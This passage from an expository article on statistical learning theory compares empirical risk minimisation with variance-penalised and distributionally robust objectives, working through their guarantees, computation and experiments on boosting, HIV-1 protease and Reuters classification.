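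These are upper bounds, and Duchi and Namkoong themselves call the ERM bound "naive". It does not use the curvature of the problem. If a prediction is off by t, with t no larger than b, the risk rises by t²/(2b). The excess loss is at most t in absolute value, so its variance is at most t². Near the best predictor, the Bernstein condition therefore holds with c = 2b, whatever the value of S. By standard large-sample theory, the average excess risk of ERM is about db/(2n), which also does not depend on S and shrinks at the fast rate. The example shows that one proof gives a tighter bound than another, but not that the penalised method predicts better.

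### A problem where ERM is slower

Xu and Zeevi state that ERM cannot achieve variance-dependent rates in general. They cite a published example for this instead of proving it. In the example, the best predictor's loss has zero variance and a rate of ln n/n is possible, but ERM converges no faster than 1/√n. Duchi and Namkoong construct a problem with these rates.

The task is to estimate the median of a quantity x that equals 0 with a small probability ε, and otherwise equals 1 or −1 with equal chance. A predictor is a number θ between −1 and 1, and its loss is |θ − x| − |x|. The best choice is θ = 0, and any other θ has an excess risk of ε|θ|. Subtracting |x| does not affect ERM, since it changes every predictor's loss by the same amount on any given example. It does change the variances, and here it makes the best predictor's loss zero on every example, so each predictor's loss equals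 its excess loss.

ERM selects θ = 1 if more than half of the sample equals 1, and θ = −1 if more than half equals −1. Duchi and Namkoong set ε = 1/√n and prove a lower bound on the probability that one of these happens. For 1,000 examples the bound is about 28%, and ERM's excess risk in either case is 0.032. The convex version of SVP has an excess risk of at most 45 ln n/n with probability at least 1 − 4/n.

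That bound is better than ERM's loss only for very large n. It is 0.31 at 1,000 examples and falls below 1/√n at about 330,000. The penalty itself helps at much smaller n. For a positive θ, the loss is −θ if x = 1 and θ otherwise, so both the average and the standard deviation are proportional to θ. SVP therefore moves away from 0 only if the sample leans to one side by more than λ standard errors. With λ = 2.5 this happens about 0.05% of the time, compared with about 30% for ERM. The structure is the same as in the coin-flip example, with θ = 0 as the constant and θ = 1 and θ = −1 as coin flips.

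Since ε shrinks as n grows, the example rules out a fast guarantee for ERM that holds for all distributions at once. Xu and Zeevi prove a general guarantee for ERM that depends on what they call the effective loss, the average amount by which the best predictor's loss exceeds the lowest loss of any predictor on the same example. In the coin-flip problem, the constant always has a loss of 1/2, while the coin flip has a loss of 0 on about half of the examples. The constant's effective loss is therefore about 1/4, although its loss has zero variance.

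### Penalising the distance from the best risk

The median problem suggests penalising the variance of the excess loss instead of the variance of the loss. Duchi and Namkoong observe that if the excess loss replaced the loss, the convex version of SVP would have an excess risk of order 1/n. They call the setting contrived, because computing the excess loss requires knowing the best predictor. For the same reason, the idea does not contradict Rigollet and Tsybakov's proof that no method that selects a single predictor has a fast rate on every problem.

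Xu and Zeevi's two-stage method needs only an estimate of the best risk, which is a single number. It uses one half of the sample to compute this estimate, m, as the lowest empirical risk. On the other half, it gives each predictor a penalty that increases with the average squared distance of the predictor's losses from m.

The average squared distance of a predictor's losses from m is their variance plus the square of the gap between their average and m. A predictor with a constant but high loss therefore has no penalty under SVP but a positive one when the penalty uses distance from m. For the best predictor, the average squared distance is close to the variance V(f*), because m is close to the best risk.

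The square of the difference between two losses is at most twice the sum of their squared distances from a common centre m. If f and f* both have losses close to m, the excess loss of f therefore has a small second moment. The converse is false, because two losses can differ by a constant 0.02, as in the storm example, while both lie far from m. The method therefore still gives a slow guarantee when the best predictor's loss is noisy.

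The size of the penalty depends on the richness of the class. Xu and Zeevi use a function ψ(r) that bounds the gap between average and expected excess loss across predictors whose excess loss has a second moment of at most r. For classes with d parameters, ψ(r) is of order √(dr/n), so the penalty is proportional to a standard deviation, as in SVP. For some richer classes, ψ(r) is of order √(r^(1−ρ)/n), where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the richness of the class.

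Xu and Zeevi prove that the excess risk is at most of order ψ(V(f*)), apart from a smaller term. Dividing V(f*) by 16 divides ψ(V(f*)) by 4 when the number of parameters is fixed, but only by 2 when ρ = 1/2. Knowing the variance therefore helps less in a richer class. Unlike SVP, their method can use only half of the examples for the final choice.

Dylan Foster and Vasilis Syrgkanis developed a similar penalty in *Orthogonal Statistical Learning* for problems where the loss depends on something else that the analyst must estimate. In a study of a medical treatment, for example, it may depend on each patient's probability of receiving the treatment. Their method splits the sample into three parts. It estimates the unknown quantity on one part and the best risk on another, then selects the predictor on the remaining part with the penalty

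36 · (δₙ/R) · (root mean square distance of the losses from the estimated best risk).

Here R is the larger of 1 and the largest possible loss, and δₙ is the critical radius, a measure of the complexity of the class that shrinks as n grows. The main term in the guarantee is proportional to √V(f*). Under the paper's conditions, the guarantee depends on the error in estimating the unknown quantity only through the square of that error, so an error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/4) does not affect the main term.

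The constant of 36 makes this penalty unsuitable for direct use in moderate samples. If δₙ is √(d/n), with d = 10, n = 1,000 and losses between 0 and 1, the multiplier is 3.6, while SVP with λ = 2.5 multiplies the standard deviation by 0.079. Foster and Syrgkanis's bound for VC classes removes a logarithmic factor from Maurer and Pontil's, but it needs an extra assumption. In the worst VC classes, δₙ contains the logarithmic factor.

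### Stable learning methods

The bounds so far depend on the size or complexity of the class. Another approach uses the training algorithm's sensitivity to a single example. An algorithm is uniformly γ-stable if replacing one training example changes its loss on any example by at most γ.

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, prove two bounds for such algorithms, and each uses a different variance. The first limits the gap between the risk and the empirical risk of the chosen predictor f̂. With probability at least 1 − δ, and for losses between 0 and 1, this gap is at most of order

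γ ln(1/δ) + √( V(f̂) ln(1/δ) / n ) + ln(1/δ)/n.

The variance here is that of the loss itself, as in the empirical Bernstein bound, although it is the true variance rather than an estimate. The other bound limits the excess risk. If the Bernstein condition holds in the version that allows ties, the excess risk of a stable algorithm that minimises the empirical risk exactly is at most of order

( γ + (1 + c)/n ) · ln(1/δ).

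The variance of the loss does not appear in this bound. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy had proved a similar bound with an extra factor of ln n on γ, which Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen remove. They also prove a bound of order ln(1/δ)/n on the excess risk of ERM, regardless of the number of parameters, for losses that are strongly convex (curved by at least a fixed amount everywhere) and cannot change too steeply.

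The rain forecast meets the conditions for the excess-risk bound. Replacing one day out of n changes the observed frequency by at most 1/n and the squared loss by at most 2/n, so γ is 2/n and the bound gives the fast rate. In the coin-flip problem, when the sample is nearly tied, replacing one example can switch ERM from the constant to the coin flip and change the loss by 1/2. So γ is 1/2 at every sample size and the bound is useless. SVP has the same problem because its choice also switches abruptly, at a different sample average.

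## A convex substitute for the variance penalty

The SVP objective is easy to compute for any one predictor, but finding the predictor that minimises it can be hard. A program can check every member of a class of a thousand, but most classes have continuous parameters, and a training algorithm then has to follow the slope of the objective downhill. That works reliably if the objective is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Absolute error, squared error and the logistic loss are convex in the parameters of a linear predictor, and averaging preserves convexity, so ERM is tractable for linear predictors with these losses.

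The standard deviation of a convex loss need not be convex. Duchi and Namkoong show this with the absolute loss |θ − x|, where x is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. At θ = 0 the standard deviation is 0.75. It falls to 0.71 at θ = ±0.25, rises to 1.41 at θ = ±2 and stays constant beyond that. A convex function cannot have a hump between two low points, or rise and then level off.

The SVP objective adds λ/√n times this function to the average loss, so the hump matters most in small samples. Suppose the sample contains each of the five values equally often. With five examples and λ = 2.5, the SVP objective has two minima, at about θ = ±0.13, and a peak between them at 0, the median that ERM selects. The peak remains with 15 examples, but with 20 the objective is convex. At λ = 13.4, the value from the covering-number bound, the peak persists up to 460 examples.

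The peak comes from negative weights. At θ = 0, the examples with x = 0 have zero loss, which is 1.6 standard deviations below the average. In a small sample, SVP gives them a negative weight, so moving θ away from 0 improves the objective by increasing their loss. The peak disappears at exactly the sample size where their weight stops being negative.

Duchi and Namkoong note in an earlier paper with P. W. Glynn, *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016), that the variance-penalised objective is already convex when the loss is linear in the parameters. Markowitz's portfolio problem has this form, since a portfolio's return is linear in the amounts invested.

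### The robust objective

Duchi and Namkoong replace the SVP objective with the worst average loss over a set of reweightings of the sample. A reweighting gives each example i a weight pᵢ, and it belongs to the set if

pᵢ ≥ 0, Σ pᵢ = 1 and ½ Σ (npᵢ − 1)² ≤ ρ.

Equal weights have npᵢ = 1, so the last condition limits how far the weights can be from equal. Dividing it by n bounds the chi-square distance by ρ/n. The robust objective of a predictor is the largest value of Σ pᵢℓᵢ over this set. When ρ = 0, the set contains only equal weights, so the objective is the empirical risk.

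The link to the variance takes a few lines. Write m for the average loss, v for the average squared deviation from m (the sample variance with divisor n instead of n − 1) and pᵢ = 1/n + uᵢ. The uᵢ add up to zero, so

Σ pᵢℓᵢ = m + Σ uᵢ(ℓᵢ − m).

The distance condition becomes Σ uᵢ² ≤ 2ρ/n². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits a sum of products to the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, and Σ(ℓᵢ − m)² = nv. Hence

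Σ pᵢℓᵢ ≤ m + √(2ρ/n²) · √(nv) = m + √(2ρv/n).

The two sides are equal when uᵢ is proportional to ℓᵢ − m, which gives the SVP weights. These weights are admissible if none is negative, which is the case when no loss is more than √(n/(2ρ)) standard deviations below the average. The robust objective is then the SVP objective with λ = √(2ρ), apart from the small difference between the divisors n and n − 1. A λ of 2.5 corresponds to ρ = 3.125.

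Four examples with losses 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 have average m = 0.2 and variance v = 0.03. At ρ = 0.5, the worst-case weights are about 0.178 on each small loss and 0.467 on the large one, and the robust objective is 0.287, or 0.2 + √0.0075. At ρ = 6, the weights on the small losses reach zero, so all the weight is on the largest loss and the objective is 0.5. Increasing ρ further doesn't change the objective, but the value of m + √(2ρv/n) keeps growing and exceeds every loss in the sample.

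The next table adds a second sample, 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, with an average of 0.3. It has the same variance as the first sample, but has an unusually low loss instead of an unusually high one.

| ρ | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5: robust | Formula | 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4: robust | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.287 | 0.287 | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| 2 | 0.373 | 0.373 | 0.400 | 0.473 |
| 6 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.600 |

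In the table, both samples receive the same penalty, 0.087, at ρ = 0.5. For larger ρ, the penalty for the low outlier cannot exceed 0.1, while the penalty for the high outlier can reach 0.3. When ρ is small enough that all weights are positive, unusually good results raise the penalty as much as unusually bad ones. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* describes the robust formulation as penalising only downside risk, unlike Markowitz's, which is too strong for small ρ.

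Because the weights are non-negative, the robust objective is convex whenever the loss is, for every ρ. A non-negatively weighted average of convex losses is convex, and so is the maximum of convex functions. In the five-point example the objective is also symmetric around 0, so 0 is a minimiser and the peak is gone. Neural networks do not get this benefit, because their losses are not convex in the parameters.

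The other consequence concerns dominated predictors, which SVP can select. If predictor B's loss is no higher than A's on every training example, then B's weighted average is no higher than A's under every admissible weighting, so B's worst case is no higher either. The robust objective can still produce a tie. Suppose A always has a loss of 0.5, and B is the same except that it is exactly right on k of the n examples. The worst case can ignore those k examples entirely if

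k ≤ 2ρn / (n + 2ρ).

With 100 examples and ρ = 3.125, A and B tie when k is five or less, which is exactly when SVP with λ = 2.5 prefers A. Breaking ties by empirical risk would select B, but an algorithm that follows only the derivative of the robust objective is not driven to make such rare improvements.

### How closely the two objectives agree

Duchi and Namkoong's Theorem 1 bounds the difference for every sample. For losses between 0 and 1,

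√(2ρv/n) − 2ρ/n ≤ (robust objective) − m ≤ √(2ρv/n),

and zero replaces the left-hand side if it is negative. The upper limit is the Cauchy–Schwarz step. For the lower one, no loss can lie more than 1 below the average, so all the weights are non-negative if v ≥ 2ρ/n, and the upper limit is then exact. If v is smaller, the left-hand side is negative, and the statement is true because equal weights are always admissible.

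With 1,000 examples and ρ = 3.125, the robust objective is therefore at most 0.006 below the variance formula, and the two are equal for any predictor whose losses have a standard deviation of at least 0.079. At this sample size, they are also equal for smaller standard deviations if no loss is more than 12.6 standard deviations below the average. The couriers' rule A meets this condition. Its losses average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and since they cannot be negative, none is more than 6.7 standard deviations below the average.

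The theorem also gives a sample size beyond which they agree with high probability. For losses between 0 and 1 with true variance σ², the stated threshold is n ≥ 44/σ², and the probability in the 2016 version is at least 1 − exp(−nσ²/11). The threshold should be n ≥ 44ρ/σ², which is what the proof uses. For example, a loss that is 0 or 1 with equal chance meets the stated condition at n = 176, but with ρ = 100 the formula gives about 1.03, which no average of losses between 0 and 1 can reach. With the corrected threshold and ρ = 3.125, the theorem covers this loss from n = 550.

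Theorem 2 extends the agreement to a whole class of predictors. If the class has d parameters, then with high probability the two objectives coincide simultaneously for all predictors whose loss variance exceeds a threshold of order (ρ + d ln³ n)/n. The remaining predictors have nearly constant losses, so their penalty is small.

The chi-square distance is the natural choice here, but others also lead to a variance penalty. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains that most smooth measures of distance between distributions, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, resemble the chi-square distance when the two distributions are close. Robust objectives based on them therefore often amount to a variance penalty when the permitted distance is small.

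### Computing the worst-case weights

If ρ is too small for all the weight to go to the examples with the highest loss, the worst-case weights are unique, and the derivative of the robust objective is the average of the examples' derivatives under those weights. Each training step therefore computes all n losses, finds the worst-case weights and updates the model with the weighted gradient. Duchi and Namkoong use ordinary gradient descent and choose the step size with a line search.

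The worst-case weights are a straight-line function of the loss, cut off at zero:

pᵢ = max(0, a + bℓᵢ).

The algorithm must find a and b such that the weights add up to 1 and reach the permitted distance. It sorts the losses and stores running totals of the losses and their squares. For a trial slope b, a binary search finds the point in the sorted list below which the weights are zero, and the running totals then give the distance without another pass through the data. An outer binary search adjusts b. Sorting takes order n log n time, and the searches add only order log(1/ε) · log n for an accuracy of ε.

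For example, take losses of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 with ρ = 2. Their average is 0.3 and v is 0.05. The lowest loss is 1.34 standard deviations below the average, beyond the limit of 1, so its weight is zero. The other three weights are 0.045, 0.333 and 0.622, which put the weights at the maximum allowed distance from equal weights. The robust objective is 0.515, compared with 0.524 from the variance formula.

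The pseudo-code in the appendix of Duchi and Namkoong minimises the weighted sum, so it needs the losses with their signs reversed. Its ρ stands for the main text's ρ/n, so an implementer also has to divide the main text's ρ by n.

Computing every loss at every step becomes expensive when the sample is large. ERM avoids this with mini-batches, which are small random subsets whose average gradient equals the full gradient in expectation. The robust objective has no such property, and a second form of it shows why. For any number η, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

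robust objective ≤ η + √(1 + 2ρ/n) · √( average of max(0, ℓᵢ − η)² ),

and the best η makes the two sides equal. In the last example that η is 0.169, which is also the loss at which the weights reach zero. The right-hand side is convex in the predictor's parameters and η jointly, so a program can minimise over both at once. However, it contains the square root of an average. The square root of a mini-batch average is too low on average, and the gradients computed from mini-batches are biased as well. Small batches make this worse.

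Ben-Tal and colleagues (2013) showed that the second form often reduces to a type of problem that standard interior-point solvers can handle, an approach that suits problems of moderate size. Namkoong and Duchi (2016) proposed a stochastic gradient method that quickly finds low-accuracy solutions, which they consider accurate enough for statistical purposes.

Another option is to replace the limit on distance with a penalty proportional to it. The second form then becomes a plain average over examples for any given η, so mini-batches are unbiased again. However, the user no longer sets ρ directly and has to find the penalty coefficient that corresponds to it. *Nested Stochastic Algorithm for Generalized Sinkhorn distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) develops a method for a related penalized objective that uses a different distance. The method solves an inner problem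 for each sampled example and updates the predictor with batches of constant size. The number of stochastic gradients it needs to bring the size of the gradient below δ grows like 1/δ⁴.

### The guarantee

Theorem 3 is the counterpart of Maurer and Pontil's guarantee for SVP. Let N be the covering number of the class at scale 1/n on 2n examples, t = ln((6N + 2)/δ) and ρ = 9t. For losses between 0 and 1 and any fixed predictor f, the predictor f̂ with the lowest robust objective satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

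R(f̂) ≤ R(f) + 2√( 2ρV(f)/n ) + 19ρ/(3n),

apart from a much smaller term, (2 + 4√(2t/n))/n. With the same probability, every predictor's risk is at most its robust objective plus 11ρ/(3n) and the same small term, so the minimum of the robust objective also gives an upper limit on the risk of the chosen predictor.

The proof starts from Maurer and Pontil's uniform bound, whose penalty is √(18Vₙ(f)t/n). Setting ρ = 9t makes this √(2ρVₙ(f)/n), which Theorem 1 relates to the robust objective. The rest follows the proof for SVP.

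With ρ = 9t, the main term of the convex version's bound is √(72V(f)t/n), while SVP's is √(32V(f)L/n), where L is nearly the same as t. The constants differ because a late step in the proof replaces √(2t) + √(2ρ) with the larger 2√(2ρ). Without that step, they would be the same. The convex version's last term is more than twice SVP's. With a covering number of 100, δ = 0.05, 1,000 examples and a best predictor whose loss has no variance, the convex version guarantees an excess risk of at most 0.54, and SVP guarantees at most 0.24. Both bounds are too loose to be useful at this sample size.

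Some rich classes, such as those of certain kernel methods, have covering numbers too large to give a useful bound. Theorem 4 handles these classes with a finer measure of complexity, but its bound multiplies the best predictor's risk by 1 + 2√(2ρ/n), which adds a term of order 1/√n even when the variance is zero. Duchi and Namkoong argue that the factor is negligible when the variance is large compared with the average loss, but it matters for a predictor like the couriers' rule A, whose losses are steady but far from zero.

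### Two median problems

In the median problem from the previous section, the quantity is 0 with probability ε and otherwise 1 or −1 with equal chance, and the best estimate is θ = 0. ERM chooses the wrong estimate if more than half of the sample equals 1 or more than half equals −1. If ε = 1/√n, half the sample is about one standard deviation above the expected number of ones at every sample size, so the chance that more than half the sample equals 1 approaches about 16% as n grows. The same holds for −1, so ERM has an excess risk of 1/√n in about 32% of large samples.

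Duchi and Namkoong's bound of 45 ln n/n for the convex version, which falls below 1/√n at about 330,000 examples, is too small. They use ρ = 3 ln n and a failure probability proportional to exp(2 ln n − ρ), as though t could be as large as ρ. Theorem 3 requires ρ to be at least 9t, so ρ becomes 27 ln n and the bound becomes 405 ln n/n, which falls below 1/√n at about 52 million examples. The rate is still ln n/n.

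The theorem's guarantee is far weaker than the method's performance here. With about equally many ones and minus ones, no weight turns negative, so the estimate leaves 0 only if the sample leans to one side by more than √(2ρ) standard errors, as under SVP. With 1,000 examples and ρ = 3 ln n, that is more than six standard errors, which practically never happens. When the estimate stays at 0, the excess risk is exactly zero.

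Duchi and Namkoong's other median problem is less favourable to their method than they suggest. The loss is |θ − x|, where x is 1 with probability (1 + ε)/2 and −1 otherwise. The best estimate is θ = 1. The estimate θ = 0 always has a loss of 1 and has an excess risk of ε, while θ = −1 has an excess risk of 2ε. They point out that for ε around 1/√n, ERM sometimes chooses −1, whereas the robust estimate, which they call "more conservative", is very likely to be at least 0, with an excess risk of at most ε.

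On average, though, ERM does better. With ε = 1/√n, it chooses −1 in about 16% of large samples and 1 in the rest, so its average excess risk is 0.32ε. With ρ = 3.125, the robust estimate stays at 0 about 93% of the time, and its average excess risk is 0.93ε. The convex penalty is easier to compute, but it can still favour the worse choice because, as in the reversed coin-flip problem, the better choice has the more variable loss.

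### The shift in the estimate

In smooth problems with plenty of data, the cost of the penalty has a simple form. Suppose the risk has a unique minimiser θ* and the loss is smooth near it. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the risk at θ*, g the average gradient of the training losses there, and b the gradient of the loss's standard deviation with respect to θ. In large samples the robust objective near θ* equals the variance formula, and its gradient is zero at the estimate θ̂. To first order,

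g + H(θ̂ − θ*) + √(2ρ/n) · b = 0,

and therefore

θ̂ − θ* = −H⁻¹g − √(2ρ/n) · H⁻¹b.

The first term is ERM's error, which averages zero. The second is a systematic shift towards parameters whose losses vary less. The penalty doesn't change the spread of the estimates, which is of order 1/√n, and the shift is of the same order.

Theorem 6 in the 2016 version of the paper (Theorem 10 in the journal version) gives the shift as √(2ρ/n) · b, without H⁻¹. The last step of the proof solves the equation above for θ̂ − θ* but applies H⁻¹ only to the first term. The rain forecast example shows that the shift should include H⁻¹. If it rains on 60% of days and the loss is the squared error, H is 2 and b is 0.98. With λ = 2.5 and 1,000 days, the shift with H⁻¹ is 0.039. This lowers the forecast from 60% to about 56%, which matches a direct calculation for SVP. Without H⁻¹, the forecast would be about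 52%.

The error also affects the paper's formula for the increase in risk. The shift raises the average excess risk by ρ·bᵀH⁻¹b/n, not ρ·bᵀHb/n. In the forecasting example, the correct increase is 0.0015, while the paper's formula gives 0.006. ERM's average excess risk in that example is 0.00024.

The gradient b equals the covariance between the loss and its gradient, divided by the standard deviation of the loss. In linear regression with squared error, the gradient at θ* is minus the noise times the inputs, and the loss is half the squared noise. If the noise is symmetric and independent of the inputs, the covariance is proportional to the average cubed noise, which is zero, so the shift disappears and the robust estimate is as accurate as least squares in large samples. Duchi and Namkoong show this for normally distributed noise.

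Skewed noise brings the shift back, but only in one place. If the regression includes an intercept, H⁻¹b is zero for every other coefficient, and the intercept moves by

√(2ρ/n) · E[e³] / √Var(e²),

where e is the noise. Suppose e is exponentially distributed with its mean subtracted and has a standard deviation of 1, as when a delivery can be much later than predicted but not much earlier. The ratio is then 0.71. With ρ = 3.125 and 1,000 examples, every prediction rises by 0.056, towards the long tail. Least squares estimates the average prediction with a standard error of 0.032. The intercept-only case includes the rain forecast, whose noise is skewed unless the chance of rain is 50%.

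### Fast rates under the penalty

A shift of order 1/√n in the parameters adds only a term of order 1/n to the risk, because the risk is flat near its minimum. Theorem 5 (Theorem 8 in the journal version) proves this without requiring smoothness. It assumes that the loss is convex and changes by at most L per unit of distance in the parameters, and that the excess risk is at least κ times the γ-th power of the distance from the best parameters, for some γ > 1.

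The argument depends on how much the penalty can favour one predictor over another. If the robust objective is no higher for f than for the best predictor f*, then the average excess loss of f on the sample is at most √(2ρ/n) times the standard deviation of that excess loss. This standard deviation is at most L times the distance between the two sets of parameters. Ignoring sampling error, the penalty can therefore lead to f only if

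κ · distance^γ ≤ √(2ρ/n) · L · distance.

For γ = 2 this limits the distance to (L/κ)√(2ρ/n), which corresponds to an excess risk of order L²ρ/(κn). Theorem 5 adds the sampling error, and for d parameters and a single best setting the excess risk is at most of order

(L²/κ) · (d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ) + ρ) / n.

For general γ, the rate in n is n^(−γ/(2(γ−1))) up to logarithmic factors. This is n^(−2/3) for γ = 4 and faster than 1/n for γ below 2. ERM has the same rates under these conditions, and the penalty doesn't worsen them as long as ρ is at most of order d ln(n/d), which is about 46 for ten parameters and 1,000 examples.

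Since the first step of the argument uses only the variance of the excess loss, it also works under the Bernstein condition, where that variance is at most c times the excess risk. For a finite class of M predictors, combining this step with Bernstein's inequality gives an excess risk of order (1 + c)(ln(M/δ) + ρ)/n, without requiring convexity. Duchi and Namkoong left open how their fast rates relate to the guarantee in Theorem 3. The same method satisfies both, but Theorem 3 uses the variance of the best predictor's loss, while the fast rates use the variance of the excess loss.

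The fast rates require a moderate ρ, but Theorem 3 often prescribes a larger one. For a covering number of 100 and δ = 0.05, ρ is about 85, which corresponds to λ = 13. In the rain example with 1,000 days, the penalty would then move the forecast from 60% to 50%. The excess risk would be 0.01, about forty times ERM's average.

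## Evidence from trained classifiers

Experiments are needed to find out how often real problems have the structure that favours SVP. Tests on real data began in 2010 with boosting and later moved to linear classifiers with tens of thousands of features. In most of these tests, the variance penalty reduced classification errors, though often not for the reason that motivates SVP.

### Boosting

In each round, AdaBoost trains a simple classifier, or weak learner, on weighted examples and adds it to a running sum with the coefficient

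α = ½ ln( weight of the examples it gets right / weight of the examples it gets wrong ).

The method amounts to ERM with the exponential loss exp(−y·f(x)), where y is the label, +1 or −1, and f(x) is the sum.

Shivaswamy and Jebara (2010) added a variance penalty to boosting in *Empirical Bernstein Boosting*. Their algorithm, EBBoost, minimises the square of the average loss plus λ times the variance of the loss. This objective does not reduce to one weight per example, so EBBoost has to evaluate every possible weak learner in every round. That is practical for decision stumps, which compare one feature with a threshold, but not for decision trees. Their 2011 algorithm, VadaBoost, instead minimises an upper bound on this objective. The bound gives each example its own weight, which combines AdaBoost's weight with its square, so VadaBoost can use any weak learner.

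If the first weak learner errs on 30% of the examples, AdaBoost gives each of those examples 2.33 times the weight of the others in the next round, while VadaBoost with λ = 0.5 gives them 1.90 times the weight. VadaBoost's coefficient α has a factor of ¼ where AdaBoost's has ½, so its steps are shorter, and squaring the weights only partly makes up for that.

EBBoost is AdaBoost at λ = 0. At λ = 1, its cost is the average of exp(−2y·f(x)), which is AdaBoost's cost for a score twice as large. EBBoost therefore picks the same weak learners as AdaBoost and halves their coefficients, which leaves the sign of every prediction unchanged. The penalty can change EBBoost's decisions only when λ is strictly between 0 and 1.

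In 2011, Shivaswamy and Jebara compared the algorithms on 18 datasets. They used half of each dataset for training, a quarter for choosing λ and the number of rounds, and a quarter for testing, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. The table gives test error rates in per cent for seven of the datasets.

| Dataset | Stumps: AdaBoost | EBBoost | VadaBoost | Trees: AdaBoost | VadaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
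| Musk molecules | 3.84 | 3.51 | 3.59 | 2.36 | 2.07 |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 4.45 | 4.12 | 4.32 | 1.89 | 1.72 |
| Ringnorm (artificial) | 13.16 | 11.74 | 12.46 | 7.94 | 7.78 |
| Spam email | 5.90 | 5.64 | 5.78 | 6.14 | 5.76 |
| DNA splice sites | 8.83 | 8.33 | 8.48 | 4.02 | 3.67 |
| Census income (a5a) | 16.15 | 16.05 | 16.22 | 17.59 | 17.16 |
| Image segments | 3.37 | 3.14 | 3.14 | 1.93 | 1.98 |

With stumps, EBBoost had a lower error than AdaBoost on 17 of the 18 datasets and tied on the other. The median reduction was about 6% of AdaBoost's error. With trees, VadaBoost was better on 15, tied on two and worse on one, with a median reduction of about 4%. These gains are consistent but small. When the task was to tell the digits 3 and 8 apart, switching from stumps to trees removed more than half of AdaBoost's errors, while adding the penalty removed less than a tenth.

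The VadaBoost comparison also mixes the effect of the penalty with that of step length. Even at λ = 0, VadaBoost's steps are half as long as AdaBoost's, and shorter steps often improve boosting by themselves. EBBoost does not have this problem, so its results are cleaner evidence for the penalty. Another baseline, RQP-Boost, keeps AdaBoost's weak learners and recalculates their coefficients under a different kind of regularisation. With stumps, RQP-Boost had a lower error than VadaBoost on 12 datasets and than EBBoost on six. With trees, VadaBoost beat RQP-Boost on 14.

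### A simulation with no noise at the optimum

In 2016 Duchi and Namkoong tested the robust objective in a simulation with 50 parameters. The loss is ½‖θ − v‖² + x·(θ − v), where v is the best parameter setting and each entry of the noise x is B or −B with equal chance. They set ρ from their theorem and averaged the risk over 1,200 runs. With B = 10 and 100 examples, the average risk was 0.71 for the robust estimate and 4.15 for ERM. With 500 examples, it was below 10⁻¹¹ for the robust estimate, which is zero apart from rounding, and 0.84 for ERM.

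ERM's published figures are about six times smaller than this description implies for nearly every n and B. ERM estimates v minus the average of x, so its expected risk should be 25B²/n, which is 25 for B = 10 and n = 100. The simulation probably differed from the description by a constant factor, which does not affect the comparison between the methods.

The sharp improvement between 100 and 500 examples has a geometric explanation. At θ = v, the loss is zero on every example, whatever the noise. The robust estimate stays exactly at v if some admissible reweighting of the examples makes the weighted average of x zero, which is possible only if the noise vectors surround the origin. By a 1962 theorem of J. G. Wendel, 100 symmetric random vectors in 50 dimensions surround the origin half the time, and 500 almost always do.

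Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that the design favours their method. The best predictor's loss has no variance, and each predictor's loss equals its excess loss, as in their median problem. Adding noise that did not depend on θ to every loss would leave ERM's estimate unchanged, but the penalty would no longer have a sharp minimum at v. It would pull the estimate only part of the way towards v, and less far as the sample grew.

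### Predicting where HIV-1 cuts a protein

Duchi and Namkoong's first test on real data used 6,590 short protein sequences, each with 50,960 features. The task is to predict whether the HIV-1 protease, a viral enzyme, cuts a sequence in the middle, as it does in 1,360 cases. They trained linear classifiers with the logistic loss on nine tenths of the data, tested them on the remaining 659 sequences, and repeated this for 50 random splits. All classifiers in the table have coefficients whose absolute values add up to at most 100.

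| | Test logistic risk | Test error | Error on cut sequences | Error on uncut sequences | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.171 | 6.39% | 18.79% | 3.17% | 5.52% |
| ρ = 100 | 0.176 | 5.92% | 17.04% | 3.02% | 4.99% |
| ρ = 1,000 | 0.194 | 5.92% | 16.33% | 3.20% | 4.50% |
| ρ = 10,000 | 0.303 | 5.67% | 14.65% | 3.32% | 2.39% |

At ρ = 10,000, the robust classifier makes about five fewer errors than ERM on a test set of 659 sequences. It makes about six fewer on the cut sequences and one more on the uncut ones.

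Its logistic risk, however, is 78% higher. Duchi and Namkoong say they cannot explain why the errors fall while the risk rises. Part of the explanation may be that the logistic loss also measures confidence. A logistic risk of 0.171 corresponds to a typical probability of 84% for the correct label, and 0.303 to 74%. A classifier can become less confident on thousands of easy sequences without changing their predicted labels. If it also corrects its predictions on a few hard sequences, it can make fewer errors and still have a higher risk.

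The gap between training and test error, shown in the last column of the table, is 0.9 percentage points for ERM and 3.3 at ρ = 10,000, which is evidence against the penalty working by preventing overfitting. The robust classifier fits the training labels much more closely than ERM does, and only part of the improvement carries over to new data. A simpler explanation is that ERM underfits at this limit on the coefficients, while training with the robust objective finds coefficients within the limit that get more of the hard examples right. Duchi and Namkoong also varied the limit for ERM. The robust classifier with a limit of 100 outperformed ERM except when ERM's limit was large, so part of its advantage comes from the baseline's tight limit.

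### Topics in news stories

The Reuters experiment used 804,414 news stories, each labelled with one or more of four topics. The rarest topic, economics, applies to 15% of them. Duchi and Namkoong trained a separate classifier for each topic on one tenth of the stories, about 80,000, and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with each tenth as the training set. Recall is the share of stories on a topic that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The last column gives an estimate of the overall error rate, calculated from recall, precision and the frequency of the topic.

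| | Recall, economics | Precision, economics | Error rate, economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.6% | 89.0% | 6.1% |
| ρ = 1,000 | 70.4% | 87.8% | 5.9% |
| ρ = 10,000 | 72.4% | 87.6% | 5.7% |
| ρ = 100,000 | 76.8% | 86.6% | 5.2% |
| ρ = 1,000,000 | 79.7% | 74.8% | 7.0% |

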